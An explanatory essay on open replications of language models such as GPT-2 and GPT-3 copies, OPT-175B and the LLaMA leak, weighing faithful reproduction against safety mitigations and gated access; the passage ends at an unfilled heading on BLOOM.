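# Open replications of AI models: staying faithful to the original or adding safety mitigations

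## What a replica is for and what a safety mitigation changes

An open replication of an AI model is a copy that outsiders train and publish so that others can study it, usually because the developer keeps the original closed. Most of this work concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Repeating someone else's experiment is ordinary scientific practice, but a good copy of a model can do the same harm as the original. Its builders can make it safer by removing dangerous material from the text it learns from or by training it to decline certain requests, but these changes make it somewhat different from the model they set out to copy.

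A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate which piece of text probably comes next. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the predictions fit the *training data*, a body of text that the developer has collected, mostly from the web. A model with only this training is a *base model*. It continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a news story. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns appear on web pages. Most developers then adjust the same weights further by training on sample conversations and on people's ratings of the model's replies, so that the model follows instructions and, often, refuses harmful ones.

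A model has *open weights* when anyone can download its weights, then run the model, examine its workings and train it further without asking the developer. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. It distinguishes both kinds from models such as GPT and Claude, which people can use only through a company's service.

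Here, the *original* is the model that outsiders copy, and its published results are the *baseline*. A *replica* is a model that outsiders train to match the original's design and performance. *Fidelity* is how closely the replica matches the original in data, training and behaviour. A *mitigation* is any measure meant to reduce the harm a model can do.

### Two originals: GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Researchers customarily published the paper, the code and the model together, but OpenAI withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code, and released a much smaller model. It feared that people would use the large one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could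 reproduce the work and publish it themselves, but it wanted to limit their number at first and allow time for a discussion.

MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI had revised its stance by May and adopted a policy it called "staged release", under which it would release larger and larger versions and pause after each to see what people did with it. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Outside partners studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for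 four different ideologies. OpenAI still published the full weights, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceding that motivated people could build such models without its help. In August it had counted more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet made a full-size copy public.

Five years later, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Import AI 375* that he suspected the slow release of GPT-2 had led to more replicas than an ordinary release would have, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. That is hard to test. He also roughly estimated that training GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 by 2024. Even if those estimates are off by a factor of several, nobody could have kept a model of that size scarce for long.

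OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on its own machines. From June 2020, outsiders could use the model only through an API (application programming interface), which let their programs send it text and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research; the model was too large for most people to run; and the company could respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful applications. It reviewed each customer's product before launch and cut off customers whose products served harassment, spam or radicalisation. Academics could also apply for access, but the company began with very few and had tens of thousands of applicants. That September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive, while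 OpenAI assured API customers that nothing would change for them.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, the original GPT-3 base models went offline on 4 January 2024. Two of the recommended substitutes, babbage-002 and davinci-002, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026. Anyone who built a copy of GPT-2 in 2019 could compare it with the original by the end of that year, but GPT-3's weights stayed closed, so a replica was the closest most researchers would ever get to them.

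### Why outsiders build replicas

One reason to build a replica is to check what the developer published. Shevlane's doctoral thesis on both releases, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes the custom that OpenAI departed from, in which researchers share a model so that other scientists can verify that it performs as described. Without the model, others have to trust the company's reported scores. Training a replica from the published description is also a harder test than downloading the original and rerunning its benchmarks, because it shows whether the described method produces the reported result.

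That makes replication worthwhile even where the original's weights are open. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Model Openness Framework* that most developers of "open" models publish the design and the finished weights but not the data, the code that processed it or the code that ran the training, so outsiders can use the models but cannot reproduce them. Little had improved by the time of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with its data recipe.

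Researchers also want to study models whose weights they cannot get. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is hard with a closed model. The model returns only text, so researchers cannot see the probability it assigned to each word, which most methods for estimating a model's confidence require. They also cannot inspect its internal workings. And they cannot be sure that what they observe comes from the model itself, because commercial products add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts that the company does not document. A replica removes these obstacles, but findings about it apply to the original only to the extent that the replica is faithful.

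Researchers also need a model that does not change. Companies alter their products, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a number is prime, in which results shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies also retire models, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can now repeat any of the research done on the original GPT-3. Downloaded weights do not change, so one group can run an experiment on them today and another can run it again in ten years.

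These purposes require different amounts of fidelity. Checking a published result requires a close match to the original, and so does continuing a series of experiments that began on GPT-3. A new series of experiments needs only a reference that stays the same throughout, and a replica with mitigations can serve as well as one without.

No replica can be perfectly faithful to the original. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open AI search systems, notes that even with the same data, code, settings and random seed, differences in hardware and software will probably lead to different weights. Outsiders seldom have the same data. OpenAI described GPT-2's dataset as the text of 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. A replicator who followed that rule would still collect a different set of pages.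 Newer models are also trained partly on the output of other models, and when those models are closed, outsiders cannot recreate that text independently.

A safety mitigation adds a deliberate difference to the accidental ones that every replica already has, and it affects the behaviour that safety researchers tend to study.

### Where a mitigation acts

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts safeguards by stage: training, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. For a replica, it is more useful to sort them by whether they change the model's weights. OpenAI (2021) offered both kinds when it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3. It offered models with new weights, trained further to follow instructions better. It also provided a free content filter that developers could place around whichever model they used, and set rules that banned malware, spam, hate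 speech and other content, neither of which changed the weights.

*Data filtering* acts earliest, removing chosen material before training starts. Deep Ignorance, for example, filtered out text that bears on biological weapons. Because training fits the weights to the data as a whole, the effect of the missing text isn't confined to a part of the model that someone could switch off or subtract. To find out what the unfiltered model would have been like, someone has to train it. A replica of GPT-2 should apply OpenAI's karma rule, which was itself a filter for quality, but adding a filter that the original didn't use makes a replica less faithful.

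*Refusal training* comes after the base model is finished. The developer trains the model further on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it for declining, which changes the weights until refusing becomes the likely reply. The developer can simply save the base model's weights first, so the project has both versions for little more than the cost of one. Getting both versions with data filtering requires a second full training run.

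Filters placed around a model are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user, and block what looks harmful. They leave the weights unchanged, so a researcher who has the weights can run the model without the filters and compare it with the baseline. Malicious users who have the weights can often remove the surrounding safeguards too, as OpenAI (2024) told the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, in its consultation on open weights. Attackers can also get past filters they cannot remove. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

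*Access and licence terms* restrict what people may do with a model. Under *gated access*, the developer gives the weights only to approved applicants who accept stated conditions. A licence may also forbid certain uses of a model that anyone can download. A developer that keeps the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can enforce its terms by closing accounts. Once others have the weights, the terms depend on people choosing to follow them. Stability AI meant to let users try its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before it published the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Licences are weaker still, and Lambert notes that the custom conditions attached to open models remain largely untested in court. White and colleagues found people adapting models with restrictive licences and republishing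 them under permissive ones, which the original terms do not allow.

Only data filtering and refusal training conflict directly with fidelity, because only they change the weights. A replica released with a filter program and a strict licence has the same weights as one released without them, so it can be compared with the baseline equally well. However, the filter and licence protect only as long as users comply with them. Changing the weights builds the protection into every copy, but this also has limits. People may train an open model further to bring out harmful abilities, and OpenAI advised developers to test for this.

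What counts as a departure depends on the original. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 models were base models with no refusal training, so a replica of either that declines requests departs from the original. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to refuse, an exact copy would have to refuse too. The *faithful version* of a replica has no mitigations that the original lacked, and the *mitigated version* is the same replica with such mitigations added.

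### The question and four answers to it

Suppose a group is building a replica of a model, and a mitigation that the original lacked would make the replica safer by changing its weights. Should the group add it, and who should receive the weights of each version? Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether the mitigation spoils the comparison with the baseline, which safety research needs the unmitigated weights, and how large the *marginal risk* is, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and sources already allow.

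People disagree about how a group should release a replica. Some favor publishing the faithful version with open weights. Others would give it only to researchers, through gated access, as Meta did in 2022 with the full-size OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3. A third view is that the group should add mitigations before it releases anything, and withhold the replica if it cannot make it safe enough. A fourth is that the group should publish the faithful and mitigated versions together, in a *paired release*, so that anyone can measure what the mitigation changed.

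## The view that the faithful version should be open to everyone

Supporters of publishing the faithful version with open weights believe that outsiders need the model itself to study it properly, and that withholding a replica protects people only briefly at best, because others can train one too. Students at Brown University in 2019 and a volunteer collective called EleutherAI from 2020 acted on this view by publishing copies of OpenAI's models. Both groups explained their reasons publicly.

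### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two master's students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replica. Neither had experience in language modelling. Anyone could download the weights or generate text in an online notebook. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, or less on slower machines. Google donated the computing, but the researchers stressed that this did not mean it endorsed their views.

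They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy. Two beginners had copied it, largely by adapting the code of another model, Grover, so many other people could do the same. They also argued that people who wanted to build detectors for machine-written text needed a large model to work with, because Grover's developers had shown that large language models were valuable for recognising text that such models write.

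The students admitted that their data differed from OpenAI's. Like OpenAI, they gathered pages from Reddit links. They then removed Wikipedia, non-English text and near-duplicates, but OpenAI had published too little about its own cleaning for them to know whether they had matched it. They dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and set no upper limit. A sample of OpenAI's data released later had documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024. The students had asked OpenAI for details several times without success. Even so, their replica predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. None of their filters was a safety mitigation. They removed Wikipedia because common tests of language models draw on it, and short documents because these tended to be badly written.

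Events soon supported the students' claim that delay was futile. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November, so the students' replica brought open access forward by less than three months. The hope for detectors has held up less well. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, Biderman wrote that nobody knew how to detect machine-written text reliably. Biderman ran EleutherAI and favoured open release as strongly as the students had.

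### EleutherAI's reasons

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Leahy had built a replica of GPT-2 the year before and decided not to release it. Most of the early members were software engineers and hobbyists. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the members wanted a model comparable to GPT-3 that the public could study, partly so that the dangers of such models would not stay hidden inside companies.

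By June 2021 EleutherAI had explained its reasoning in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It started from the possibility that the first AI to transform society would be a much larger version of GPT-3, with no new scientific idea in its design. If so, researchers could learn about the dangerous system by studying its weaker predecessors. Some of that research requires access to a model's weights, especially interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Some also requires a large model, because certain abilities barely show in small ones, such as few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the input.

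GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It was much less sure about later ones. Until then, people could do safety research on models that resembled the dangerous ones but were still fairly harmless, and EleutherAI wanted researchers without rich employers to be able to do that research.

EleutherAI thought that withholding a replica would waste this period without stopping the most dangerous actors. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that making a known design bigger was enough to produce such a model. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group wrote. Companies in the United States, China and South Korea were already training similar models. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause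 more than 99% of the harm, and expected those actors to have the money to build their own models.

EleutherAI saw language models as only the latest tool for disinformation. It argued that troll farms were cheap and recommendation algorithms already spread falsehoods, so society needed to study the attacks and build defences whether or not one more model was public. The group called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had banned Photoshop.

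In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper on the group's largest model, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) also argued that the companies that warned against releasing large models kept using their own, and that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. They expected their release to do little to speed up the race for more capable AI, because the leading laboratories already had better models. They expected the release to benefit mostly people with less money.

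EleutherAI would not, however, have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urged others to think carefully about what, how and when they published.

Most of these reasons support open weights in general and give little reason to prefer a faithful replica. A researcher could study few-shot learning, for example, on a replica whose builders had removed instructions for making weapons. Biderman's Senate statement comes closer to a reason for leaving mitigations out. Biderman argued that acceptable use depends on the setting, which a developer cannot know in advance, so it is better to publish full information and let each user decide. A novelist, a content moderator and a school would set different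 limits. This argument works well for offensive language but less well for help with a biological weapon, which is acceptable in hardly any setting.

### What EleutherAI released

In 2021, EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. It released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Phang and colleagues report that each was the largest public English-language model of its kind when it came out. All were base models without refusal training. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources that include scientific papers, web pages, books, computer code and emails from the energy company Enron.

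GPT-J took about five weeks to train on Google's chips, and EleutherAI published it with its code, a notebook and a demonstration website (InfoQ, 2021). With GPT-NeoX-20B, it also published the weights from every thousandth of the 150,000 training steps so that researchers could watch abilities develop. The model's Apache 2.0 licence permits any use, including commercial use. When it announced the model, EleutherAI (2022) held back the download for seven days to thank the donors of its computing, not for safety reasons.

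EleutherAI relied on warnings to protect users of *GPT-NeoX-20B*. The model card, the information sheet that accompanies the weights, describes a research model that people should not deploy as it is or expose to the public without supervision. EleutherAI warned that the Pile contains lewd and offensive text and that the model may produce such text unprompted. It advised users to check the output before showing it to anyone and to tell readers that a machine wrote it. It left assessing risk and bias to whoever adapted the model. These instructions are sensible for a careful user, but a careless or malicious one can ignore them. The audience has also grown well beyond specialists. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, recently showed almost 880,000 downloads in a month.

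Like the original GPT-3, these replicas lacked mitigations, but they were not close copies. According to VentureBeat, EleutherAI conceded early on that its models would deviate from GPT-3 because OpenAI had withheld key details. GPT-NeoX-20B has about a ninth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3, divides text into tokens differently and has several changes to its internal design. One of these changes was a programming mistake that the team noticed too late to restart training. Black and colleagues considered the training data the biggest unknown in any comparison with GPT-3.

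Their test results show the effect. OpenAI never confirmed the sizes of the models it sold, but EleutherAI assumed that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-J, and that DaVinci was the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The figures are the percentages of correct answers when the input contained no examples.

| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
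| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| Likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-J is close to Curie on the language tests but nearly three times as good at two-digit subtraction. According to Black and colleagues, the better subtraction is probably due to the many equations in the Pile. A choice of data unrelated to safety therefore made some results very different from the original's.

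Other researchers had reported that worked examples did not help a model on a large test of academic knowledge, but they had tested only GPT-3. EleutherAI's models improved substantially when given five examples, as did a third family of models, FairSeq. Without open models, people might have kept assuming that the GPT-3 result applied to language models in general.

### Whether others could build it anyway

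EleutherAI's case depends heavily on the claim that others will have the model regardless. But a company can train a model without giving spammers access to it. Black and colleagues said they released a large model because almost all others at the time were closed or available only on request. So the release did make a difference to people without money or connections. EleutherAI answered that such people cause hardly any of the harm, but it offered no data for its 1% and 99% figures. The guess is plausible for state propaganda but much less so for harassment or spam, where the harm from many small offenders adds up.

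The group also reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could train such a model, just about anyone could. This argument understates the importance of the donations, since a group that planned to flood the internet with propaganda would probably have had to pay for its own computing. Google supplied computing for OpenGPT-2 and GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied it for GPT-NeoX-20B. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, found it "quite mysterious" that Google was helping these replications without acknowledging it, though he credited EleutherAI for publishing its reasons.

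The bill was already substantial. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 1,830 hours, or about 176,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that comes to roughly $350,000. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text:

- GPT-NeoX-20B: 20 billion parameters × 472 billion tokens
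- GPT-3: 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens

GPT-3's parameter count multiplied by its number of training tokens is about five and a half times the same figure for GPT-NeoX-20B. At the same price and efficiency, a full-size replica would have cost nearly $2 million before salaries and failed attempts, which is more than two master's students could have paid. Black and colleagues wrote that small laboratories often could not build such models because of the engineering and capital required.

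Prices fall fast, however, as Clark's estimates for GPT-2 suggest. Withholding a replica therefore delays access for a period that depends on how expensive the model is and how fast computing gets cheaper. EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that its lead over replications was about six months at best. A delay of a few months mattered little for GPT-2, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. But if a model can find security holes in widely used software, six months might be enough to repair many of them.

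By 2026 supporters could make a stronger version of the argument, because they no longer had to predict that others would build comparable models. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If equally capable weights are already available for download, a replica adds little, even if it cost millions to train. The argument applies only to replicas that are no stronger than the available models and no easier to misuse. It does not defend a replica that answers dangerous requests which the existing models refuse or lack the knowledge to answer.

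### From weak models to strong ones

EleutherAI openly cited the weakness of its models as a reason for releasing them. In the comments on an article by Hobbhahn and Räuker about whether safety research speeds up AI, a commenter summarising the group's position said one reason was that its models were "far behind the frontier". Someone replied, agreeing that the models helped safety research but pointing out that researchers with no interest in safety could use them too, and asked how far people should go in opening formerly closed models for the sake of safety research.

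The evidence that GPT-3 was harmless was also narrower than it looked. By mid-2021 people had used it for about a year, but only under OpenAI's supervision. The lack of a malicious AI takeover in that year is decent evidence that GPT-3 was incapable of one, but little evidence of how much spam or harassment people would have produced by running the weights unsupervised on their own computers.

A threshold based on parameter count also becomes less useful over time. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and a developer can make a much smaller model more dangerous through better data or further training. EleutherAI's own results gave a small hint of this. GPT-NeoX-20B did better at two-digit subtraction than a model thought to be almost nine times its size, though it did worse than that model when the numbers were longer.

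So the argument carries over to 2026 only for some replicas. Someone who trains a faithful copy of GPT-3 today can rely on it with more confidence than EleutherAI could, because open models of that strength have been public for years. The argument does not support copying a current leading model, because the original has been in use for months at most, under its developer's supervision, and a good replica would by definition be close to the frontier. Black and colleagues tied their conclusion to the circumstances of early 2022, and a group that wants to use it now would have to show that its own replica is comparably weak for its time.

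### The case in 2026

Supporters now rely less on the argument that models are weak. In the Senate statement, Biderman argued that closed models are no safer and that their dangers are "just hidden". Biderman thought the safety filters on commercial products did more to make models look safe than to make them safe, and that outsiders could easily get around them. With an open model and open training data, anyone can check whether the model is repeating its sources and trace a bias back to the text that caused it. Companies prevent this for closed models, and Biderman accused some of suspending the accounts of researchers who tested the limits.

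The largest recent statement is an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as leading the coalition behind it. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including EleutherAI, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which signed somewhat after the first signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent the US government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds.

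Much of the letter is about lower prices, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength to find weaknesses and rehearse their responses. They add that outsiders cannot see when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still want any protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

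This argument almost reverses the one EleutherAI made in 2021. EleutherAI thought publishing was safe because the models could do little, while the signatories want open models because they are so capable that defenders need them. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the kind of harm. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and release a fix within days. Nobody can do the same for human vulnerability to a new virus, so an open model with expert knowledge of biology may help an attacker a good deal before it helps anyone else. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier in biology, because the first demonstration could be a catastrophe and the weights would already be widely copied.

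Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that it answered three days later with a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that powerful models could be used for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but insisted that the company had never called for a ban on open weights.

The letter does not mention replicas or models without mitigations. A developer could sign it and still filter its training data and train its open models to refuse harmful requests, so the 270 signatures show support for open weights, not for publishing the faithful version of every model. Not all the signatories publish their own best work. Meta, long the best-known publisher of open weights in the United States, had released its first closed model in April.

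EleutherAI, the group that did the most to make unmitigated replicas of GPT-3 public, has also changed its emphasis. Now a non-profit institute with 15 staff, it still holds that independent researchers must be able to study powerful models, and still publishes models with their data and intermediate weights. But it also develops safeguards for open-weight models that keep working when someone trains the model further, and runs a programme on safety in pretraining with the research organisation FAR.AI.

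## The view that only researchers should get the faithful version

Gated access leaves the model unchanged but restricts who can have it. Approved researchers get a replica they can compare directly with the original, and the developer hopes spammers and harassers never get it. Meta tried this with OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, which it released on 3 May 2022, three months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B to the public.

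### Why Meta left the mitigations out

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of base models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is the same size as the largest GPT-3. The researchers closely followed OpenAI's published design and training settings. Like EleutherAI, they wanted more outsiders to study such models, in their case for work on bias, toxicity and robustness.

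Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B often wrote toxic text and repeated harmful stereotypes, even when the prompt was fairly innocuous, and that prompts that triggered this behavior were trivial to find. They cited thirteen papers on ways to reduce such problems, including the one on InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. But because their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3, they wrote, "we choose not to apply these mitigations in this first release". They left that work to later users, especially anyone who planned to deploy the model.

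Few developers have stated the choice so plainly, but replication explains only part of it. Zhang and colleagues did not have GPT-3's data, so they assembled their own. They left out parts of the Pile that seemed to make training unstable and added a large collection of Reddit comment threads. They later suspected that this unmoderated text was why OPT-175B produced toxic replies more often than GPT-3. Their dataset was never an exact copy, and they had already dropped data to stabilize training, so they could have dropped the worst comments too. They had a better reason to leave out refusal training, which the original GPT-3 also lacked.

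The paper also argues, on more principled grounds, that the research community as a whole should define risk, harm and toxicity, and that it can do so only if it has models to study. A company that removes whatever it considers harmful before release has settled part of the definition by itself.

### What Meta offered instead

Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B on request to academic researchers, people in government and civil society groups, and industry research labs. Anyone could download the smaller models, up to 30 billion parameters at first and 66 billion soon afterwards, under the same licence.

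Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allows only non-commercial research. It forbids military and nuclear uses, surveillance, and the processing of biometric data. Meta can end the licence at any time by giving notice, and a breach ends it automatically. But the licence does not require researchers to store the weights securely, keep them confidential or delete them when it ends. Researchers may even distribute copies for non-commercial research if they include the licence text with each one.

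Meta AI wrote in its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), that the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Zhang and colleagues wanted people to measure the limitations of language models before companies deployed them widely, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". But Joelle Pineau, who advised the project on responsible conduct, acknowledged in an article reposted by Binus University that many groups inside Meta wanted to use OPT-175B commercially.

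Meta also published its code, a model card and a logbook of the training run. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and the team repeatedly changed settings midway to stop the model's errors from growing out of control. Papers usually omit such details. Every unplanned change affects the final weights, so publishing the details helps anyone trying to reproduce Meta's replica, but it doesn't make the model less likely to produce abuse.

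Models that researchers share as scientific results circulate freely, with what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity", even though anyone can also use them as practical tools. Gated access restricts who can get the model without changing the model itself. It can work only if the developer chooses the right people and they don't share the weights.

It also requires a model that outsiders cannot easily build. OPT-175B met that condition better than GPT-2 had. Hugging Face's *OPT*, an information page for the 66-billion-parameter version, says training OPT-175B took 992 of Nvidia's A100 processors about 33 days. At the two dollars per processor-hour used earlier for GPT-NeoX-20B, those roughly 786,000 processor-hours would cost about $1.6 million. EleutherAI's argument that others would have the model anyway was therefore weaker for OPT-175B, at least for individuals and small groups.

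Zhang and colleagues instead hoped that sharing OPT-175B's weights would spare other teams from repeating the expensive training, which they estimated had emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 for GPT-3. That good reason for sharing the weights gives little support for restricting access, because a team that Meta turned away had to train its own model or do without.

### Why the line fell between 66 and 175 billion

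All the OPT models learned from the same data, and none had mitigations. If the lack of mitigations made OPT-175B too risky for the public, Zhang and colleagues needed to explain why the 66-billion-parameter model could be public, and they did not. Presumably Meta reasoned that larger models are more capable and that only OPT-175B matched the GPT-3 model OpenAI was selling.

Capability is a reasonable concern, but it does not justify drawing the line between OPT-66B and OPT-175B. OPT-66B was more than three times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so Meta was already giving everyone a larger model than they could get elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues themselves cited evidence that new abilities can appear suddenly in models with far fewer than 175 billion parameters.

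Spammers might well have preferred OPT-66B to OPT-175B because it needed less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B's weights take up about 350 gigabytes and OPT-66B's about 132. Meta AI said that its code could run the largest model on 16 of Nvidia's V100 processors, an achievement but still far more hardware than most people had. *GPT-Free*, a newsletter article on the release, reports that Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI said he would love to use OPT-175B but that few research labs had the infrastructure. Meta therefore restricted access to the model that was most expensive to misuse, and many of the researchers it approved would also have had trouble running it.

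For the smaller models, the licence was the only restriction, and it was soon misreported. In a forum thread called *Facebook/opt-30b license*, a user pointed out that Hugging Face listed the 30-billion-parameter version under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The site corrected the label, but anyone who had already downloaded the model had good reason to think they could build a product on it.

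Meta soon stopped using size to decide which models to gate. In February 2023 it gated its next language model, LLaMA, even though the largest version, at 65 billion parameters, was slightly smaller than the OPT model that anyone could download.

### Who gets through an application form

By late July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested OPT-175B. Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). That is about 15 approvals per 100 requests. The rejection rate was probably lower than this suggests, because several people at one university may have applied separately and Meta was still granting access gradually.

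Staff checked each form by hand. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at a university or industrial laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. These checks take little effort and would stop most spammers. However, they measure professional standing, which is only loosely related to whether someone can be trusted with the weights or has a good idea for using them.

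The students behind OpenGPT-2 and most of EleutherAI's early members would have done badly on such a form. Newcomers with no publications or institutional affiliation would have had low priority, as would people who just wanted to explore the model.

The licence's terms excluded more people. Its ban on surveillance extends to "any research or development relating to surveillance", so it seems to rule out studying how a government could use language models to monitor its citizens. That is a strange restriction for a release meant for research into harms. Licensees must also cover Meta's legal costs if someone brings a claim over their use of the model, which is easier for a large university to promise than for an independent researcher.

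Restricting access also makes published results harder to check. The OPT-175B licence is personal, so a sceptic who wants to rerun an experiment has to apply separately, and Meta may no longer be approving applications. This is a weaker form of the problem OpenAI caused when it retired the original GPT-3. Researchers who already have the OPT-175B weights can keep working, but anyone new still depends on Meta.

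The public was supposed to get research on the model's dangers in return for accepting these drawbacks. But most of the requests that Meta AI chose to describe were for other things, such as protein design, mathematical proofs, data compression and translation. These projects are worthwhile, but most did not obviously need a model without mitigations.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's LLaMA was a new model, not a replica, but Meta distributed it much as it had OPT-175B. Approved researchers downloaded the weights under the *LLaMA License Agreement*, which has the same non-commercial, non-transferable grant. On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone uploaded the model to the message board 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing large files directly between users' computers. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that it then spread through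 several AI communities. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak regrettable but predictable given the "seemingly minimal protections". They reported that ChatGPT refused a request for a note in which someone's son begs for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. Meta had relied on restricting access to make up for LLaMA's lack of refusals, and the leak removed that restriction.

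The senators exaggerated when they wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in its size and sophistication. OPT-66B was slightly larger, and BLOOM, another model that anyone could download, was nearly three times as large. They had better reason to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop them passing the weights on.

The number of recipients matters a great deal, because a single leak is enough. Suppose that each recipient has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the probability of at least one leak is

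1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Meta had approved 668 recipients for OPT-175B by July 2022. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 49%. At one in two hundred, it would be 96%. These per-recipient chances are only illustrations, and a single approved university may give dozens of people access to the file. Still, they show why better vetting achieves little on its own when the list of recipients is long. A developer could make a leak much less likely by approving ten groups instead of hundreds, but that would exclude most of the researchers it built the replica for.

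Restricting a model's weights to researchers may still delay people who cannot find a leaked copy or do not know how to use it. LLaMA's weights were circulating about a week after their release to researchers, which was too little time to study the model's risks, let alone prepare for them. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked almost as quickly the year before. Two cases do not establish how often leaks happen, especially since weights that do not leak get no news coverage. But nobody can reverse a leak, so a developer should release weights to researchers only if it would accept everyone having them.

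### BLOOM: open weights with forbidden uses

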